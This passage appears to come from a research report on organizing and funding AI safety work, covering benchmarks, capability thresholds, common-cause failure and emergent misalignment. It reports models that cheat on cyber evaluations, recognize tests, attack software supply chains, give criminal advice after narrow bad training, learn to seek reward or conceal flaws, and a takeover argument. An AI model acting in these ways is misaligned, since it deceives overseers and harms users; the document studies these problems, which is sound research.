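### Outputs and outcomes

Most of the numbers so far are *outputs*, meaning things a team produces or scores it achieves, such as attacks blocked in a test. An *outcome* is a change in the harm that people suffer. The smallpox campaign counted both vaccinations, an output, and cases, the outcome. If vaccinations rose but cases did not fall, its managers would know something was wrong.

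For the worst AI harms, outcomes are almost impossible to observe. Suppose that the chance of a major AI-assisted biological attack is 1 percent a year and that a safeguard cuts it to half a percent. The chance of twenty years with no attack is then about 82 percent without the safeguard and about 90 percent with it. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguard worked, and that is too long to wait to judge a biology team. Maiwald and colleagues describe their measures as proxies for capability and note that no benchmark yet connects such measures to biological risk.

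Frequent harms are easier to measure. A bank can compare its fraud losses before and after it adopts a new defense, and Anthropic reports at least one visible outcome from Glasswing, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Threat domains therefore differ greatly in how measurable they are, and the ones that worry people most, because a single event could be catastrophic, are among the least measurable. In those domains, a funder can see progress only in outputs.

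This strengthens an old complaint, made in the dispute over selective primary health care, that measurable work displaces important work. A hypothetical funder might support two projects. One will certainly remove 5 percent of some risk. The other has a one-in-ten chance of removing 80 percent of the same risk, and otherwise achieves nothing. The second is the better choice because it removes 8 percent on average, but nine times out of ten it will produce no results. A funder who renews grants based on results will usually end it, even though nobody made a mistake.

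Nobody knows the real figures for this example. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events or precise models to calculate them from. They prefer policies that help under many assumptions. In the example, if the chance were one in twenty, the second project would remove only 4 percent on average and be the worse choice. An advocate of alignment research can always claim one in ten instead, and the claim is hard to refute. Weak evidence is a good reason to discount an estimate, but it does not justify treating the value of unmeasured work as zero. A funder can guard against both errors by setting aside a fixed share for work with no short-term metric and having other specialists judge its quality.

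### When a safety score measures general ability

Shared problems have also had metrics, and some of them were misleading in 2024. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

The researchers first collected the scores of several dozen models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used a standard statistical method to find the single combination of scores that accounted for the most variation among the models. This combination, which explained about 71 percent of the variation among chat models, gave each model a capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking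 matched the capability ranking, from −100 percent for opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones.

Scores on two common alignment benchmarks had correlations of 78.7 and 62.1 percent with general ability. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. The correlations were about as strong as those among the tests of general ability themselves, which averaged 67.5 percent.

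This is a serious criticism of those two benchmarks, but a weaker one of alignment research. In one benchmark, users compare two anonymous models and vote for the answer they like better. In the other, a language model grades answers to 80 questions in a way designed to match human preferences. People prefer correct and well-written answers, which capable models produce more often. Neither benchmark was designed to reveal whether a model would deceive its user or take a harmful action nobody had asked for. The correlation alone doesn't prove a benchmark useless, since greater ability does prevent some accidents. In practice, it means a safety team should get credit only for improvement at a given level of ability.

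Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that gave models random scores would pass their check.

The models in the study, such as Llama 3, are now several generations old. Evaluators have since moved toward tests that record what a model does as an agent in a simulated setting. In April 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an update on its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

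### Measuring a shared problem

A test from September 2026 shows that evaluators can measure one form of misalignment. AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tasks in simulations and looked for unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI found that the model carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The result has most of the properties that supporters of threat domains want. The behavior is definable, security experts can recognize it, the target is zero, and evaluators can compare models. Unlike the preference benchmarks, the test clearly measures more than general ability, since the newer model did worse than its predecessors. But one comparison within one company's models is much weaker evidence than a correlation across dozens of models. The test also covers only a single behavior, which a developer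 could train away without removing the underlying tendency.

Another difficulty is that a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts, a problem that affects tests of knowledge less. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform, and the agent worked out AISI's name despite the institute's precautions. A low count of bad behavior could therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it recognized the test.

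But threat-domain teams still face this problem when they measure only dangerous skills. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may receive credit for a skill it lacks. The institute also found that the usual limits on computing change how capable an agent appears, so the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the limit evaluators set. Domain experts therefore need measurement specialists to tell them whether a score reflects the model's actual ability. A funder who values a cyber team for its clear results should include those specialists in the cost.

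## Duplicated work and neglected gaps

If every threat-domain team hires its own measurement specialists, those specialists will often solve the same problems separately. A list of threats can also leave out a harm that nobody thought to include. Both points favor organizing around shared core problems, but some repeated work is valuable, and teams that work on shared problems miss things too.

### When repeating work is worthwhile

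*Replication* is repeating work to check it, while wasteful duplication is rebuilding something that another team could have shared. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the teams would learn anything from getting different results. If two teams run the same test under the same conditions and get different scores, either one of them made a mistake or the score is less stable than it looked. They may learn nothing from different scores if each team designed its own test.

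The UK institute AISI tests AI agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in the institute's first published result and in 6 of 10 in a later one. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference, so neither result is reliable on its own.

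Other repeated work does not help verify results, because developers use their own versions of public measures. OpenAI ran its own version of CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can exploit real software flaws, on a subset of the tasks, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-5.5's score of 81.8 percent with results on the full set of 1,507. Anthropic calculates a well-known index of general ability from its own selection of benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

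### What domain teams rebuild

Cyber and biology teams need much of the same infrastructure to test AI agents. Both need a sealed-off place to run untrusted code, a record of every request to the model, and enough computing power. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026), every team that attempts serious evaluation develops much of this infrastructure from scratch.

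Domain teams also face the same decisions about how to draw out a model's full ability. In the network attack, raising an agent's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. A biology team testing an agent must also choose a budget, and could easily set it too low. The AI Security Institute published a general protocol for such experiments in 2025.

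Expert panels overlap less. In a Delphi study, specialists make estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The procedure and the software for combining estimates work for any subject, but each subject needs different panelists. A cyber panel can start from decades of records of breaches and software flaws. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues want specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and biodefense, who would have to estimate success rates for attacks that nobody has tried. RAND and other organizations have run such exercises for biology, but none has yet estimated every stage of an attack with a method that several companies accept.

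### Thresholds for cyber, biology and AI research

Each company writes its own capability thresholds, with separate ones for each domain. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and tried to derive a common floor for three domains, meaning a minimum trigger for stronger safeguards and a shared way to measure it. A company could still set a stricter trigger.

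For cyberattacks and biological weapons they begin with the same formula:

*expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success*

In their cyber model, for example, criminals make 80 million attempts a year to take over accounts by phishing. If a tenth succeed and each success costs $10,000, the annual harm is $80 billion. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all types of attack. They then adjust this figure for how the company releases its AI model. Open weights can count for more than public access through the company's servers, and access for a few vetted customers counts for less.

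| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | OpenAI has two, Google DeepMind one, Anthropic none | Similar at the lower level, different at the upper | All three concern faster AI progress |
| Unit | Dollars a year | Casualties | Speed of progress relative to the past trend |
| Main evidence | Incident records and simulated attacks | Expert judgment and tests of single stages | Benchmark scores over time |
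| Proposed floor | Any completed run of the 32-step attack | None yet | Five times the trend for three months |

In cyber, a model would reach the proposed floor if it sometimes completes the whole network attack on a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 (2 of 10 attempts) and Mythos Preview were the first models in the comparison to do so, in April 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to trigger, although the company started Project Glasswing that month. Under the common floor, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

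The rule is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, but it doesn't. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the type of interval they chose, any success puts it there. Accepting a single success may be right anyway, since one genuine success proves that the model can do it.

The dollar figures are much less well supported than the trigger. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to AI at Mythos Preview's level of ability would cause about $68 billion a year in extra harm, but they chose most of the inputs themselves and left out any help that AI gives to defenders. They do not base the floor on this estimate.

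The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are similar, since all of them concern help for people with limited skills or resources. Measurement is difficult because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to check estimates against, and no standard test covers the whole path from planning to release. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps people write a plan, come closest, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence that a floor would need and do not propose one for use now.

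Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so its thresholds are based on the speed of progress. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is double the usual rate for a year. If "several" means three, both imply twelve months of extra progress, because OpenAI's threshold brings fifteen months' worth in three months and Anthropic's brings twenty-four months' worth in twelve. The proposed floor is OpenAI's threshold, because reaching it takes a more capable model and all three companies should therefore be able to accept it. By the proposal's calculation, Anthropic's models improved at 2.66 times the trend over the 134 days before Mythos Preview, well short of the floor.

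The two thresholds require the same amount of extra progress, but they are not interchangeable. A year of progress at three times the usual pace would add two extra years' worth, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires, without reaching the common floor. A floor that every company can accept may be too high to give much protection.

The attempt shows fairly well what cyber and biology teams can share. They can use the same structure for calculating risk, the same rules for handling uncertainty, and the same audits of how companies release models. An auditor who checks whether impostors can pass as vetted customers, or how often users get around monitoring, needs the same evidence for both domains. The tests, units of harm, experts and final trigger have to stay separate.

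The comparison is already dated. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cyber threshold, a level with no equivalent at the other two companies. By then OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Shared tools as a partial remedy

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has removed some of the duplication. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, retired its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and a companion library offers over 200 ready-made tests. The institute's playbook adds guidance on isolating agents, managing access to models and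 running large computations. These examples come from the institute, which had no reason to mention teams that tried Inspect and gave it up.

Shared software can spread mistakes, however. If twenty teams use the same scoring code and it has a bug, all twenty will report the same wrong number and may take their agreement as confirmation. Teams can avoid most of this risk by sharing tools for routine work and having someone repeat the most important tests with independent software, which takes far less work than building twenty separate systems.

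### Risks that no team owns

A *gap* is a risk that no team is responsible for. A risk is not a gap if a director has considered it and decided to spend little on it, because the director can revisit that decision.

Loss of control was close to being a gap until recently. Its risk models were still underdeveloped in early 2026, as the UK institute's advert noted, even though officials had taken an interest in it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, list three legal frameworks that address it: a California law, a bill in the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Methods have lagged behind these frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, has three risk tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself.

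The AI Security Institute wanted its new team to write out specific scenarios, such as a model deceiving its developer while the developer's staff are using it. The team would set out each scenario's causal steps and assumptions, then tell the institute's testers which experiments would show whether it could happen. Without that work, testers can measure dozens of abilities and still not know which ones matter. Some governments are further behind. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10–20 percent within five years and notes that Australia has no national risk assessment to compare it with.

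Persuasion is a different case because OpenAI tracked it and then stopped. The first version of the company's framework covered four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the new version, it tracks a risk if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new," and either instantaneous or irremediable. It left persuasion to its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning, and the staff who investigate influence operations.

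Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out OpenAI's removal of its persuasion threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to this change more than to any other, and argued in general that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail will not work. OpenAI still had people responsible for persuasion, but much of their work came after release, and there was no longer a threshold to test against beforehand.

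Persuasion was more likely excluded because harm had to be instantaneous or irremediable than because persuasion couldn't be measured. The AI Security Institute published large experiments measuring it in *Science* in December 2025. A slow change in public opinion, however, could be serious without meeting either condition. Criteria like these keep a list manageable, but they almost inevitably exclude gradual harms.

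European regulation then brought the subject back. The EU's code of practice names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers it. But OpenAI has no detailed tiers for manipulation and believes that monitoring after release may be a better defense than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which can consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless. However, OpenAI has not stated a level at which a model would be too manipulative to release.

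Harms from many interacting agents are less likely to be any team's responsibility. Suppose thousands of companies let AI agents buy supplies, and all the agents respond to a rumor of a shortage by ordering more. Their orders would create the shortage, even though each agent did what its owner wanted and would have passed any test of a single model. None of the four categories in OpenAI's governance framework clearly fits this problem. The nearest match at the UK institute is probably the societal resilience domain in its 2025 agenda, which included unstable markets. A single developer could not test for the problem, because the agents might run on several companies' models. In 2026 the institute studied 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what tasks agents perform. This at least helps show where agents might affect one another.

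Outsiders cannot always tell whether anyone is responsible for a risk. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

### What general teams miss

Organizing around shared problems leaves a different kind of gap, in domain knowledge. Leading models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology, while human experts score about 22 percent. A general measurement team might conclude from this that the danger is already extreme, without asking, as a biologist would, which part of an attack the test covers.

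An attacher must complete every stage to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly, a 2 percent chance of producing the agent and a 10 percent chance of delivering it. The overall chance is 0.1 percent. A model that made the planning perfect would raise it only to 0.2 percent, while one that increased the chance of production to 20 percent would raise it to 1 percent. Anterola and colleagues think that the physical and hands-on stages still stop most attackers, although laboratory automation is weakening those barriers. They also found no test that measures delivery directly. Someone without domain knowledge might never notice that such a test was missing.

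Some of the barriers to a biological attack, such as DNA screening, are outside AI, and a team that works on making models honest has no reason to study them. Screening closes only one route, since an attacker may look for a natural sample of the pathogen instead. If two independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent, and closing one lowers it to 10 percent. Choosing between better screening and better security at culture collections requires understanding both.

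Other gaps are easy to miss because noticing them takes two kinds of expertise. In October 2026 the UK institute tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it seems. Programmers would not know which tools matter, and biologists might not think to test the agents' programming skill.

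### How separate the research communities are

Shared work depends on people who know each other's fields, and such people are scarce between at least two fields, AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship between safety researchers and ethics researchers, who work on problems such as bias and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 relevant papers. They then sorted the papers by whether the terms came from safety, ethics or both.

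The researchers found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within either the safety group or the ethics group. If the two groups were similar in size, random pairing would produce about half. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5 percent when the group labels were shuffled at random. The two groups are clearly separate but still have some connections.

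Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the communities. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors. More than half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

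The study does not compare threat domains, and co-authorship does not show who reads whose work. It is still relevant because safety and ethics researchers study many of the same models and share subjects such as transparency. If a common subject has not led these two groups to work together, a biology team and a cyber team will probably not start doing so just because they test the same model.

Evidence about cybersecurity and AI safety professionals is more indirect. For its team on loss of control, the UK institute asked for deep familiarity with either cybersecurity or AI alignment, which suggests that it did not expect to find many people with both. But the fields borrow from each other. The institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to adapt the security industry's practice of reporting software flaws so that it also covers failures of AI safeguards. *AI Loss of Control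 Risk* (2026), a report on warning signs, has a cybersecurity professional among its three authors.

### Who pays for shared research

The AI Security Institute's funding calls mostly divide money by problem rather than by threat. In 2024 it offered a bounty for new evaluations and for software that lets models act as agents. The Alignment Project's £27 million is for alignment research. A separate program for "systemic" safety, which concerns society's resilience to AI, chose 20 projects in 2025 and offered each up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million, about a seventh of the alignment fund. A project on, say, interacting agents would therefore have had a much smaller fund to apply to than one on alignment.

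Economists would expect a government to pay for much of this work because it is a *public good*, something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Suppose a published method for detecting deception in models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five companies. It is worth $20 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay.

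Domain safeguards have part of the same problem, since most of the people a filter protects from a pathogen are not the company's customers. But a company that builds a filter gets some private benefit, such as legal compliance or protection from scandal, and its rivals do not automatically get the filter, whereas they get the full benefit of published research. A cyber team's manager faces a similar choice within an organization when a better test environment would come out of the cyber budget and help everyone else.

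Companies acknowledge that they depend on each other. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem." OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

Companies still address some shared problems. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own models adds about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to Constantin, and the company pays because it would suffer directly if one of those models caused damage. Apollo and METR use Inspect for similarly practical reasons, and METR contributes to the code. Work is likely to be most underfunded when its results help every developer but improve nobody's product, as with standard expert panels for biology or tests of how different companies'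 agents behave together.

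## Evidence that different AI harms share causes

Shared research is easiest to justify when the harms it addresses share causes. Safeguards against biological misuse and cyberattack might fail for unrelated reasons, or one defect in the model might cause both to fail. Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate how much a shared cause matters.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers use several barriers to prevent an accident, so that it happens only if every barrier fails. Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, and each fails to start once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both generators fail once in 10,000 times. But if they are in the same basement, one flood can stop both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

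Suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from causes that stop both. The chance of a shared failure is then a tenth of 0.01, or 0.001, which leaves each generator a 0.009 chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance of losing both is

*0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108*

or about once in 925 times. That is almost eleven times as often as if the failures were independent.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. Adding a third generator in the same basement would reduce joint failures only from once in 925 times to about once in 1,000, whereas three independent generators would fail together once in a million times. With two generators, halving each one's own faults would reduce joint failures to once in 980 times, while halving the shared causes would reduce them to about once in 1,720.

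AI developers also use several barriers, an approach known as defense in depth. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes it as combining many independent measures, none of which can ensure safety alone. But independence is hard to achieve. If a company builds a monitor from the same base model as the system it watches, both may have the same blind spots.

A shared cause makes failures in different threat domains more likely to happen together. Because these domains involve separate harms, rather than several barriers against one harm, this doesn't increase the expected number of failures. A shared cause matters mainly because fixing it could help in every domain it affects.

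Whether that repair is the best use of money depends on how much of the harm comes from the shared cause. Suppose five domains carry equal expected harm, and a tenth of the harm in each comes from a cause common to all five. Removing that cause would eliminate half as much harm as one domain carries. Removing every cause specific to biology would eliminate nine-tenths as much, so at equal cost the biology project would be better. The shared project would be better only if the common cause accounted for more than a sixth of the harm. There is no good estimate of that fraction for AI, so evidence that a shared cause exists doesn't show that removing it is the best use of money.

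### Two arguments for putting core problems first

Some researchers and funders would spend most AI safety money on core problems, especially alignment. They often argue both that one cause underlies many harms and that one harm outweighs all the others.

Developers cannot yet reliably give a model the aims they intend, so separate domain teams may each be working on different effects of one underlying fault. This argument for a common cause gets stronger as the teams delegate more of their work to AI, such as finding software flaws or grading test answers. If the models that do this work are untrustworthy, every team that relies on them has the same problem.

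Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more pessimistic version of the argument in 2022. He expected a model's abilities to generalize to new situations much better than its alignment, and thought most alignment research was not addressing this. If he is right, training that kept a weaker model aligned could stop working as the model became more capable, and every domain that depended on that training would lose protection at about the same time.

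The biggest-harm argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have a reason to take control from humanity, and might succeed. Someone convinced by this can accept that engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and mass unemployment are serious dangers and still give all their money to preventing a takeover.

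The two arguments support different grants. The biggest-harm argument does not require harms to share a cause, and it is a case for a vertical program whose threat domain is loss of control. A funder relying on it would turn down work that made today's models more honest but had no prospect of working on a superintelligent one. The common-cause argument would support that work even if superintelligence never arrived.

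A smaller risk can also be the better target for funding. Suppose a funder puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20 percent and the chance of an equally bad engineered pandemic at 2 percent. If $10 million would remove either a thousandth of the takeover risk or a fiftieth of the pandemic risk, it would lower the chance of a takeover by 0.02 percentage points or the chance of a pandemic by 0.04. The pandemic grant would therefore do twice as much good, even though a takeover is ten times as likely.

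Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two objections to the takeover argument itself. The first is that moderate power may serve most goals about as well as extreme power, without requiring a fight with humanity. They reply that a goal with no natural limit would benefit from ever more resources, and that taking them might require little effort from a vastly superior system. The second objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits instead of a single goal that the system pursues consistently. They reply that a system able to plan would still recognize that power is useful, and that its habits could include seeking power. They consider the takeover argument credible but not established. Current models cannot settle that dispute, but they provide some evidence on the common-cause argument.

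### Dangerous abilities rise together

The most obvious shared cause is general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading models. The table shows how the best results changed.

| Area | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
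| Self-replication | Success on simplified versions of the necessary steps | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to PhD-level experts | About 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above (2025) |

Chemistry scores trailed biology scores but were catching up quickly. Current ability is already higher than these figures show. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and in 2026 it reported a doubling every few months.

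Many things improve over the same few years without sharing a cause, so it is more informative to ask whether a model that is good at one task is also good at others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

*predicted score = S-curve of [slope × (capability − difficulty)]*

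The S-curve converts the result to a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability exceeds difficulty. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average.

Ho and colleagues assumed a single number for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it cannot capture everything. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software repair and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. But studies that did not assume a single number have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found one that explained 79 percent across a newer set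 of benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found much the same in 2024.

These studies provide more evidence about cyber and autonomy than about weapons. The 38 benchmarks include Cybench and several tests of AI agents, but none directly tests dangerous biology or chemistry. AISI's results cover those subjects, but mainly as trends over time. The correlations also do not prove that one underlying ability drives all the scores, because companies may be spending more on every subject at once.

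Which explanation is right makes little difference for planning, because under either one the next leading model will probably bring new dangers in several domains within a short period. The biology and cyber teams will then need computing power, test engineers and management attention at the same time. A company that gives each team only enough for an average month will be short of all three when a new model arrives.

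Using results from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found that general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. How much effort a company puts into defenses seems to matter much more. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker, partly because some monitors cover only one domain. Still, a single weakness in a model's safeguards can expose several domains at once.

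General ability is therefore a shared cause of AI harms, but it offers few shared remedies. A safety team cannot remove it without making the product worse, and only a company or government can decide not to build the next model. By contrast, the data filters that O'Brien and Maiwald each tested reduced knowledge in one dangerous domain and left the rest of the model largely intact.

### Bad behavior that spreads between subjects

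Traits other than ability can also make a model dangerous in several domains. The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who further trained well-behaved models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training on bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

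The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the better estimate of how common misalignment was.

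Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code alone was evidently not enough to cause it. It seemed to matter whether the answers looked like the work of someone who would harm the user. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not cause the misalignment either, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

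Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. Training on correct advice had no such effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

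Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. A score contains much less information than a complete bad answer, so the model had not just copied its malicious behavior from examples. They suspect that the training drew on something already in the model.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features became more active after the bad training, including one they named a "toxic persona." Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the retrained models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. When they searched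 a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

On this account, a model learns many characters from human writing, and training it on bad advice in one subject makes a bad character more active in every subject. Nadaf's experiment gives the account some causal support. Blocking a small set of internal directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding those directions to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. However, the block also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared because there was no bad behavior to spread.

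This evidence has other limits. All of Nadaf's results come from one model. After training on insecure code presented as material for a security course, that model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on ordinary insecure code. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment with the ordinary code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes the persona explanations for relying on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity.

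The effect is also fairly easy to weaken. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that training on bad medical, financial or sports advice led to misalignment in 27 to 35 percent of answers to unrelated questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used the same three kinds of advice on two other models but made half of the training data ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models was significantly misaligned, at 18 percent. Real training data is usually mixed too. Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 good examples. They found more deception and sabotage of oversight in models that exploited the grading of real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment.

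Even so, the experiments show a weakness in dividing work strictly by threat. A cyber team might train a model on flawed code, for example to study attacks, and then test only its coding. Those tests would not show whether the model had also begun to give dangerous medical advice.

The evidence is weaker for misuse. In these experiments, the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. A criminal who wants help with malware needs a capable and obedient model, and the results don't suggest that the model also needs a toxic persona.

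### Why traits spread in training

Besides spreading through bad examples, a trait can spread through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more common, along with anything that tends to accompany it.

Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers conceal a flaw, and that the grader, who cannot see the flaw, gives those answers an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5. The average reward for all answers is then 0.52. If each round of training multiplies an answer's frequency by its reward divided by the average reward, the share of answers that conceal a flaw rises to 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.52, or about 23 percent. After ten rounds it is 61 percent, though nobody intended to reward concealment.

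Biologists use the Price equation to describe the same process in evolution. In its simplest form, applied to training, it is

*change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward*

Covariance measures how far two things vary together. In the example it is 0.016, and dividing that by 0.52 gives the first round's increase of about 3 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a small simulation where the reward depended only on an action's quality. Traits that happened to occur with high quality became more common, and those that occurred with poor quality became rarer. The study also applied the equation to the training of small language models.

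Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they argue that identifying the pressure is crucial for designing interventions that address the root cause of misaligned traits. They also predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings.

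Training on varied tasks may favor general strategies over tricks that work on only one task. If a model makes 100,000 attempts at one task, a trick specific to that task can earn a reward 100,000 times. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, each trick has only 100 chances to earn a reward, but a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, still has 100,000. *Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model that led to the same hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the varied training that makes a model useful in every domain could also teach it one bad habit that it carries into all of them.

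Evidence from large models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test that used invented documents to teach models that their grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else, then measured whose wishes each model followed. The average shift toward the grader was 86 percent for an open-weight model trained to exploit its grading, against 33 percent for the unmodified version. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the main experiment on Olmo 3, which has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Apparently, training can produce reward seeking but does not always do so. Both tests were artificial, and the cyber evaluation incidents of 2026 are a more realistic test.

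### From shared cause to shared remedy

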